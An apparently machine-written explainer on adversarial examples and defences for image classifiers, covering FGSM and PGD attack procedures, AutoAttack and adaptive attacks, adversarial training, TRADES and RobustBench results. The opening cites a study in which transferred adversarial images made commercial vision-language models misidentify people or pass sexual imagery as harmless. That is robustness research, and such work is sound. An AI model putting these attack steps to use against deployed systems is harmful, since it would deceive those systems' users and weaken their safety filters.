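# Adversarial Training and Randomised Input Transformations: What They Do for the Stability of Neural Network Predictions and Explanations

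## What are adversarial examples, and what counts as a defence?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gives a wrong output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. For example, a change too faint for a person to see can make a classifier label a picture "ostrich" when it had labelled the original correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Researchers have proposed defences ever since, but many failed under the first careful attack.

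For years adversarial examples had few practical consequences. That has begun to change with vision-language models, which answer questions about images and which people use to check facts or compare products. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used a standard attack to create altered images against publicly available networks. They then tested the images on commercial systems whose inner workings they could not see, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. In hundreds of attempts to make six such models misidentify a person or pass sexual imagery as harmless, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

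### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. These are usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A neural network uses them to compute a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score.

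The loss is a single number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. It is near zero when the network is confident and right, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each showing how the loss would change if one value rose slightly. Training computes the gradient with respect to the network's weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient with respect to the image's 3,072 colour values, and adjusts those values to increase the loss. The same software computes both gradients, so an attacker who has the weights needs no special tools.

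Directed search of this kind can make a network fail with much smaller changes than random noise needs. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would cause a failure on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as large left 51% of the digits correctly classified, even though people could hardly read them.

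### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, because an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to cause any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack).

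Capability usually means a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change that the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Two norms dominate:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one colour value. A budget of 8/255 lets every one of the 3,072 values move at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squares. With a budget of 0.5 the attacker can push a single value halfway across its range, or move all 3,072 values by a little over 2/255 each.

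A value of ε means little without its norm. On RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models, the standard budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. An attacker who changes every value in an image by the full 8/255 makes a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual L∞ budget is 4/255.

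A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. An attacker without even that access can build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they also fool the target, as they did in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider such transfer attacks the realistic danger, since companies guard their weights and can limit the number of queries. That is a fair point about deployed systems, but researchers still test defences against white-box attackers because a model that resists an attacker with full knowledge also resists one with less, and the reverse does not hold. Carlini and colleagues borrow the rule from cryptography that one should assume the attacker knows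 how the defence works. The fresh random draws a defence makes may stay secret, provided that the attacker knows the distribution they come from.

Norm budgets only crudely measure whether two inputs look the same to a person. Rotating a photograph slightly changes many pixels by enough to put it far outside any of these budgets, but a person still recognises what it shows. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, therefore describe robustness within a norm budget as necessary but not sufficient for real robustness. They add that even this simplified problem remains largely unsolved.

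### Why small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an explanation that needs only a linear model. Suppose a classifier computes a score w·x + b from the 3,072 numbers x of a CIFAR-10 image, and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose also that every weight in w is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that a picture of a cat scores 0.5.

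The attacker has an L∞ budget of ε = 8/255, about 0.031. Wherever the weight is positive the attacker lowers the value by ε, and wherever it is negative the attacker raises it by ε. Each move takes 0.01ε off the score, which is a trifling amount, but all 3,072 moves pull the same way. The total shift is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|) = ε × ‖w‖₁ = (8/255) × 30.72 ≈ 0.96,

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm of the weights, is the sum of their absolute sizes. The score drops from 0.5 to about −0.46 and the cat becomes a dog. No other change within the budget could do more, since every value has already moved as far as it may in the most harmful direction. (The sum ignores values so close to 0 or 1 that they have no room to move.)

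If the attacker instead chose each move's direction by coin toss, most of the moves would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.01 × ε × √3072, or 0.017. That is far too small to overcome a margin of 0.5, which is why random noise is a weak attack. The attack's success also depends on the norm. Under the L2 budget of 0.5, the largest possible shift is 0.5 times the Euclidean length of w, or about 0.28, which is too small to change the label from cat.

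The L∞ shift also grows with the number of inputs, because the small changes to each input add up. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and weights of the same size, the shift would be only 0.25.

Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. This claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it on real networks, which consist of many linear pieces joined together. The paper reports that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on different pieces, and that the network bends more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one. So the linear example proves that high dimension alone is enough to create adversarial examples, but it probably doesn't fully explain them in deep networks.

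### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), also from Goodfellow and colleagues, applies the linear recipe to any network for which the attacker can compute a gradient:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
2. Add ε to every value whose slope is positive and subtract ε from every value whose slope is negative.
3. Cut off anything that falls below 0 or above 1.

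The formula is x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), where y is the correct label. It gives the exact worst-case change for the linear classifier above and an approximation for a network. The approximation is often good enough to cause errors. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues made one undefended network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The weakness of FGSM is that it takes a single long step along slopes measured at the starting point, and in a network the slopes change along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and measures again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. For an L∞ budget it runs as follows:

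1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, set it back to the limit (this is the projection), and keep it between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, and if the model still answers correctly, perhaps try again from another random start.

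An L2 version steps along the gradient itself and shrinks the change whenever its length exceeds ε.

Such a climb is not guaranteed to reach the highest loss within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They also used PGD for defence, by training a network to minimise the loss that the attack maximises.

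### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The two can differ widely even for the best models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at the L∞ budget of 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

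Robust accuracy under any particular attack is an upper estimate of true robustness, which is the share of images for which no permitted change leads to a wrong answer. At 8/255 each colour value has up to 17 permitted settings, so a single CIFAR-10 image has as many as 17 to the power of 3,072 variants, too many to test. An attack searches a minute part of that space. If it finds a change that fools the model, the image is not robust, but if it finds none, a better attack might still succeed.

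A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the prediction for a given image. The share of images that are both certified and correctly classified is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested an MNIST model whose developers had reported 96.38% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.3. Stronger attacks lowered this to 93.96%, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so the true figure lies between those two. Most models have no such proof, so estimates of their robustness depend on the quality of the attack.

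A weak attack can make a defence look far more robust than it is. One cause is gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. This can happen by accident. If a network's scores are very large, the probability of the correct label comes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model with this fault. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made the attack work again without changing any predicted labels.

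Their remedy for bad testing was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients and proceeds by random search. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. A network that its designers had built to have erratic gradients shows why the variety matters:

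| Test on the same CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 79.28% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| PGD variant, cross-entropy loss | 39.99% |
| PGD variant, alternative loss | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four, worst case for each image | 18.50% |

The original paper had reported 52.4%. On another model, accuracy was 89.48% under one PGD variant and 0.00% under the full set. For 48 of 49 models, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the model's original paper, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points. AutoAttack is still the standard tool at RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

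Even so, Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack only as a minimum test. A fixed set of attacks is not adapted to how a new defence works, and designers can defeat it without making the model any safer. Some recent defences add spare "dummy" classes to the network's output. A standard attack counts pushing the image into a dummy class as a success and stops, although the defence can still recover the right label. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) says the resulting figures severely overestimate robustness.

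The proper test of a defence is an adaptive attack, which is designed to break that defence with full knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Nearly all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defences, mostly with simpler attacks. They concluded that this work could not be automated. That conclusion is now dated, because AI agents working alone broke 37% of a collection of real defences in *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), and AI systems have improved a great deal since. If anything, a defence that only its own designers have attacked deserves less trust now than it did in 2020.

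### What counts as a defence

A defence, then, is a change to a model or to its inputs that comes with a stated threat model, and its robust accuracy means something only after serious adaptive attacks, or with a proof. Four families have received most of the attention:

- Adversarial training generates adversarial examples against the model as it learns and trains the model to label them correctly.
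- Random transformation defences alter each input at random before classification, for example by resizing it or adding noise, so that the attacker cannot know exactly which version the model will see.
- Purification passes the input through a generative model, which has learned what ordinary images look like, in order to wash out the adversarial change.
- Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer, which makes it possible to prove that small changes leave the answer as it was.

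All four are meant to keep the prediction stable, but some users also need a stable explanation. A doctor whose software flags a scan may want to know which part of the image led to the result. A feature attribution shows this by scoring each pixel's influence. If an invisible change to the scan moves the highlighted region from one lung to the other while the diagnosis stays the same, the doctor has no good reason to believe either explanation.

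The defences might help here, because many attributions are computed from the same gradient that an attacker follows. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) lists several earlier papers in which adversarial training made these gradients easier for people to interpret. However, an explanation that is easy to read can still change when the image is altered invisibly.

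## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop, so that the network learns from adversarial examples made against its current weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with FGSM in 2014. The version that lasted comes from Mądry and colleagues, who used PGD and wrote the goal of the training as a formula:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

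Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change to the image, and E for the average over labelled images. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximisation, and the defender tries to solve the outer minimisation. Because the maximum is inside the average, each image has its own worst change, which the attacker must search for separately.

If the inner maximum, the highest cross-entropy loss that any permitted change to an image can cause, is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the correct label always keeps more than half of the probability and no attack within the budget can succeed. Training with PGD is meant to lower this maximum, but PGD may not find it, so the training doesn't guarantee that every such attack will fail.

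### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set the budget at 8/255 and used seven attack steps of 2/255. One round of training then runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and shift every colour value at random by up to 8/255.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on the images: seven steps of 2/255, each followed by the projection back into the budget.
3. Hold the altered images fixed. Compute the gradient of the loss on them with respect to the weights.
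4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient, discard the altered images, and go on to the next batch.

Seven steps can change a pixel value by up to 14/255, almost the full width of the permitted range. One random start per image is enough, because each pass through the data uses a new one. The loss is computed only on the altered images.

A wide network's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 3.5% after ordinary training and 45.8% after adversarial training. Adversarial training requires more network capacity than learning to classify clean images. A small MNIST network that could learn to classify clean digits assigned every image to the same class when trained with PGD.

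On MNIST, the first layer of a larger network learned to use only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so it did little more than compare each pixel with a threshold. Small changes to a pixel well below the threshold therefore had no effect. When the researchers built such features into models by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled the models on every test image.

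### Why follow the gradient at the worst point?

Step 3 treats the altered image as if it were an ordinary training image. This needs a justification, because the worst change depends on the weights, and once they move a different change may be worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, supplies one. Write φ(θ) for the robust loss on one image, the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted δ. If L is smooth in θ and a single change δ* attains the maximum, then

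∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

Intuitively, δ* is already the attacker's best choice, so shifting it slightly gains the attacker almost nothing, and only the direct effect of the weights remains.

Neural networks violate each of these conditions. Their loss has kinks because common building blocks such as the ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) are not smooth. Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands exactly on a kink. PGD also finds only local maxima, so, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes, the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. Their argument is reasonable, but a poor enough point can stall training altogether. *Optimization and Optimizers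 for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case where the gradient at a wrongly chosen point is zero.

Uniqueness is the condition that has caused real trouble. Mądry and colleagues stated that stepping against the gradient at any maximiser always lowers the robust loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) proved this false. Cevher, one of its co-authors, gives a small counterexample in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. There is a single weight θ, the attacker picks δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is θδ, so the robust loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ is a maximiser. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, and a step of any size makes θ negative and raises the robust loss.

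Zero was already the best value in that example, so no update could have helped. With a second weight, an update can help, but whether it does can depend on which of two equally strong attacks is used. Suppose the loss is θ₁δ + θ₂/2, so that the robust loss is |θ₁| + θ₂/2, and both weights start at zero. There, δ = 1 and δ = 0 both maximise the loss. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is (1, ½), and a step of size η against it raises the robust loss by 3η/4. If the attack returns δ = 0, the gradient is (0, ½), and the same size step lowers the robust loss by η/4.

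Such ties, or near ties, seem to be normal in real networks. Cevher's slides show that attacks on the same image from different random starts end far apart but with similar losses. Latorre and colleagues designed a training method that picks a proper descent direction among the maximisers. On CIFAR-10 it gained robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. However, PGD training still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation (a standard rescaling layer), and current theory doesn't explain why. There is also no general guarantee that adversarial training will converge. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that if the attacker and classifier take turns giving their best response, the process may never converge, even for a linear classifier. The case for following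 the PGD gradient is therefore mostly that it works in practice.

### A case with an exact solution

For a linear classifier nobody needs PGD, because a formula gives the worst change. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out this case. Let the label y be +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", and let the score be w·x + b. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right. Logistic regression, the standard way to train such a classifier, minimises the average of

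log(1 + exp(−m)).

The attacker wants the smallest margin. As in the earlier example with 3,072 colour values, the best attack reduces it by exactly ε‖w‖₁. The inner maximum is therefore

log(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖₁))),

and adversarial training is ordinary logistic regression with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from every margin. The cat in that example had a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47. Subtracting 0.96 leaves a margin of −0.46 and a loss of 0.95, and training now works to reduce this second figure.

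The effect on the weights is easiest to see in a single update, which changes weight wᵢ in proportion to

p × (y·xᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ)),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label on the attacked image. The first term is ordinary learning. The second pulls every non-zero weight towards zero with the same force, whatever its size. A weight can grow only while the link between its pixel and the label, averaged over the images with the hard ones counting for more, is stronger than ε. Pixels with weaker links end up with a weight of zero, so the classifier gives up the many faint clues whose small shifts added up in the attacker's favour.

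This resembles adding a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep the weights small, except that the pressure on the weights doesn't stay constant. It weakens as the factor p shrinks towards zero, which happens once the model classifies an image correctly by a wide margin.

Under an L2 budget, the Euclidean length of w replaces ‖w‖₁, so the best weights depend on the threat model. *The best algorithm for adversarial training* builds on this point, arguing that training should enlarge the margin measured in the same norm as the permitted changes, and that earlier methods fall short because gradient descent has its own implicit bias towards certain solutions.

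### TRADES: separating mistakes from instability

Mądry's objective mixes two kinds of failure. A model can be wrong about the original image, or it can be right about the original and change its answer nearby. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate them:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but would get wrong after a permitted change. For the RobustBench leader, the natural error is 6.4% and the boundary error is about 18.3%, so most of the remaining error comes from instability.

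Reducing one of the two errors can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues imagine inputs on a line from 0 to 1, divided into stripes of width ε whose true labels alternate. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but every point lies within ε of a different label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but its predictions never change, so its robust error is also 50%. Real photographs of cats and dogs surely don't alternate like this, so the example proves only that a trade-off is possible.

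Their training method, TRADES, gives each error its own term:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second compares the outputs on the clean image and an altered one, so it penalises any change of answer, including a change away from a wrong answer. The attack inside the loop also changes, with PGD now searching for the x′ whose output differs most from the clean output. PGD cannot start from x, because the difference is smallest there and the gradient is zero, so TRADES first adds a little random noise. Since the second term contains no labels, it can also use unlabelled images.

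The factor 1/λ sets how heavily TRADES penalises unstable predictions. In tests of a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, increasing 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. With 1/λ = 6 and the wide network that Mądry and colleagues had used, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 47.0% for Mądry's model. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.9% compared with 87.3%.

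### The cost, and how to cut it

An ordinary training step passes each image forwards through the network to get the loss, then backwards to get the gradient. Every attack step needs another such pair of passes, so training with K attack steps takes roughly K + 1 times as long as usual. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports timings that fit this estimate well. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 105 seconds with seven attack steps and 25 seconds with one. A variant called "free" adversarial training took 13 seconds, because it gets the gradients for the image and the weights from the same backward pass. The first two times are about 8 and 1.9 times the third, close to the predicted 8 and 2. However, the "free" method has to repeat each batch several times, and it needed as long as PGD to reach the same robustness.

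Wong and colleagues argued that one attack step is enough if it starts from a random point. They shift each pixel value by a random amount within the budget of 8/255, take one FGSM step of 10/255, and clip the total change to 8/255. All the models below were also trained with two general speed-ups: low-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls.

| Training on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
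|---|---|---|---|
| One step, from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The researchers confirmed that the robustness was real by computing exact guarantees for small MNIST networks. At a budget of 0.1, the one-step model had a proven robust accuracy of 96.8%, against 96.7% for a PGD-trained one. The paper's headline compares 6 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy with the 80 hours reported for PGD training. Most of this difference comes from general speed-ups, which brought PGD training itself down to 17.5 minutes. The single attack step accounts for a factor of less than three.

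### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The model becomes steadily more robust, then loses all its robustness within a single pass through the data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse around the 23rd pass. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

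A network can lower its loss on FGSM examples by becoming robust or by bending its loss surface so that the gradient at the starting point no longer leads to the adversarial examples. To measure how constant the gradient stayed within the budget, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared its direction at an image with its direction at a random point nearby. On their scale, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, the average fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse, so the training had unintentionally produced gradient masking.

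They found the same collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. When they set that filter to zero, the measure recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it gave the network more varied examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but pushing every value to the edge of its range, which removes most of the variety. Robust accuracy hardly changed (50.6% against 50.5%). They argued that the random start merely makes the average change smaller, so a straight-line estimate of the loss is more accurate. In line with this, a plain FGSM step of 7/255 with no randomness did as well as the random start when they stopped training before the collapse. In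 their tests, the random start also failed completely at a budget of 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the random start postponed the collapse from about the 20th pass to the 70th.

Several remedies exist:

- **Stopping early.** A small PGD test during training reveals the collapse, and the developer keeps the last good model. This gives up robustness: at a budget of 16/255, one-step training stopped in time reached 22.2%, against 30.7% for ten-step PGD.
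- **Switching to PGD for a while.** *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) ran PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse began, and the model recovered each time.
- **Penalising bent gradients.** Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty when the gradients at an image and at a random point nearby diverge. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but it makes one-step training about three times slower, which uses up much of the saving.
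- **More noise.** N-FGSM draws its starting noise from twice the budget and doesn't cut the result back afterwards, as *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) and *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describe.
- **A second attack step.** *RegMix* (2025) presents two-step PGD as a compromise between cost and robustness, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it collapse at larger budgets too.

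N-FGSM succeeds with longer changes than plain FGSM, which counts against the theory that shorter changes are what make these methods work. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* argues that the existing remedies come without an adequate explanation of the mechanism. Many fast methods can still collapse, according to *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), so it is sensible to test with PGD throughout one-step training.

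### Robust overfitting

Training with many attack steps has a slower problem called robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020. As *GRAPE* (2026) summarises their finding, the model keeps improving on adversarial versions of its training images while its robust accuracy on test images stalls or falls. The attack still works, unlike in the sudden collapse, but what the model learns from it stops carrying over to new images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion have evidence that the two problems are distinct. With GradAlign, one-step training never collapsed in 200 passes, but test robustness still fell slightly when training continued beyond 30 passes.

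The simplest remedy is again to stop training when robust accuracy on held-out images peaks. *GRAPE* also lists data augmentation (training on varied copies of each image), regularisation, and averaging the weights from several stages of training. Another approach replaces hard labels with soft ones. Hard labels assign 100% probability to "cat" for every cat image, however the attack has blurred it, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) cites evidence that they often lead to robust overfitting. Soft labels, which the model produces from its own predictions, leave some probability for other classes. Adversarial weight perturbation shifts the weights as well as the images in a harmful direction before each update, so that training favours solutions that stay robust under small shifts of that kind.

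Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace the problem to the objective. The attacker in the min-max formula maximises cross-entropy, but a real attacker wants a wrong answer, and the change with the highest cross-entropy may not produce one even when another change would. Suppose one change to a CIFAR-10 image leaves the correct class with a probability of 40% and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes. The loss is 0.92, but the answer is still right. Another change leaves the correct class with 45% and gives 55% to a single rival. The loss is only 0.80, but the answer is wrong. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first change, so the network never trains on the second.

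Their alternative, BETA, runs an attack towards each wrong class to raise that class's score relative to the correct one's, then trains the network on the most successful result. The network still minimises cross-entropy, so the attacker and the network now optimise different objectives. In Cevher's slides, the learning curves on CIFAR-10 show robust overfitting for ten-step PGD training but not for BETA. However, BETA needs nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10, one for each wrong class.

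### What current methods change

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still begin with Mądry's formula and mostly keep PGD in the loop, but they change other parts of training. *GRAPE*, for instance, questions the practice of training the same fixed set of weights throughout. Other methods, which *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) surveys, aim to preserve accuracy on clean images by using a normally trained model's output on the clean image to correct the robust model's output on the adversarial one.

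Researchers have disagreed for years over how to treat images close to the decision boundary, where a tiny change can flip the model's answer. Two of the methods in that survey, GAIRAT and MAIL, give these images more weight because they are the most vulnerable. Other methods weaken the attack on them. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on CIFAR-10 that supports weakening the attack. They selected the training images that the model classified correctly but that a change of only 0.8/255 could flip, then reduced the attack on them from 8/255 to 0.8/255 or to zero. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and clean accuracy rose with a suitable reduction. When they did the same to the remaining images, robustness fell sharply.

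Such images may be impossible to defend. A model whose prediction changes within 0.8/255 is unlikely to learn to keep it stable at ten times that distance, and training it to do so complicates the decision boundary for nearby images. Wang and colleagues based a training method on the result. It uses a smaller, fixed attack for these images and adds a loss term that makes predictions vary smoothly between altered copies of the same image. They report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than four standard methods, including TRADES, and 14 more recent ones.

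## How much robustness does adversarial training buy, and at what cost?

An ordinary network listed on RobustBench correctly labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10's test images, but it labels none correctly when AutoAttack can change each colour value by up to 8/255. The leading adversarially trained network correctly labels 93.68% of the unaltered images and 73.71% of the attacked ones, so it gains almost 74 points of robust accuracy and loses about one point of clean accuracy. That one-point loss understates what the robustness required, because the leading network also trained on 300 million artificial images that the ordinary network did not have. Most adversarially trained models lose far more than one point of clean accuracy.

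### The record so far

Under AutoAttack, the model that Mądry and colleagues trained has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and the TRADES model has 53.08%. Much of the later progress came from additional training images. Five RobustBench entries share one network design, called WideResNet-70-16:

| Year | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
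| 2020 | Real images from outside CIFAR-10 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 1 million synthetic | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training recipes also changed, so the additional images don't account for all of the improvement. But in the first two rows, which come from the same paper, the additional images raised robust accuracy by almost nine points.

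The current leader is a larger network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the top model belongs to a different entry, MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step to Bartoldson's trained network. That figure comes from AutoAttack, and an adaptive attack that replaces the filter's gradient with a more useful approximation lowers it to 73.10%, slightly below the network without the filter. The other two MeanSparse models tested this way, one on CIFAR-10 and one on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking (the same kind of small photographs in 100 classes), also fell below their unfiltered networks. The CIFAR-100 model dropped from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% without the filter. The filter therefore seems to have made AutoAttack less effective without making the models any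 safer. Bunzel's leaders on ImageNet (62.12%) and under the L2 budget on CIFAR-10 (87.28%) also use MeanSparse, so those figures may be too high as well.

The maintainers expected this kind of problem. *RobustBench*, the 2021 paper that introduced the ranking, invited outside researchers to run adaptive attacks so that new defences would not simply be tailored to AutoAttack. No model on the CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 list is newer than 2024.

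### What it costs in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy but not the accuracy an ordinary network of the same design would achieve. Bunzel's VanillaBench compares the 186 robust models on RobustBench's four tracks with several references, including the best ordinary model ever published for the dataset and an ordinary network with the same architecture. The same-architecture comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training. But for 94 of the 184 models that have one, no published figure existed for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used the figure for a related architecture.

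| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to matched network | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

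The 17.5-point figure for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. Bunzel puts the top CIFAR-100 model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its substitute, implying that the substitute reaches 95.34%. The same substitute has exactly that accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a common design of similar type, reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 comparison seems to include a CIFAR-10 figure by mistake, so the 14.0 points from exact matches are a safer estimate, although they are based on only ten models.

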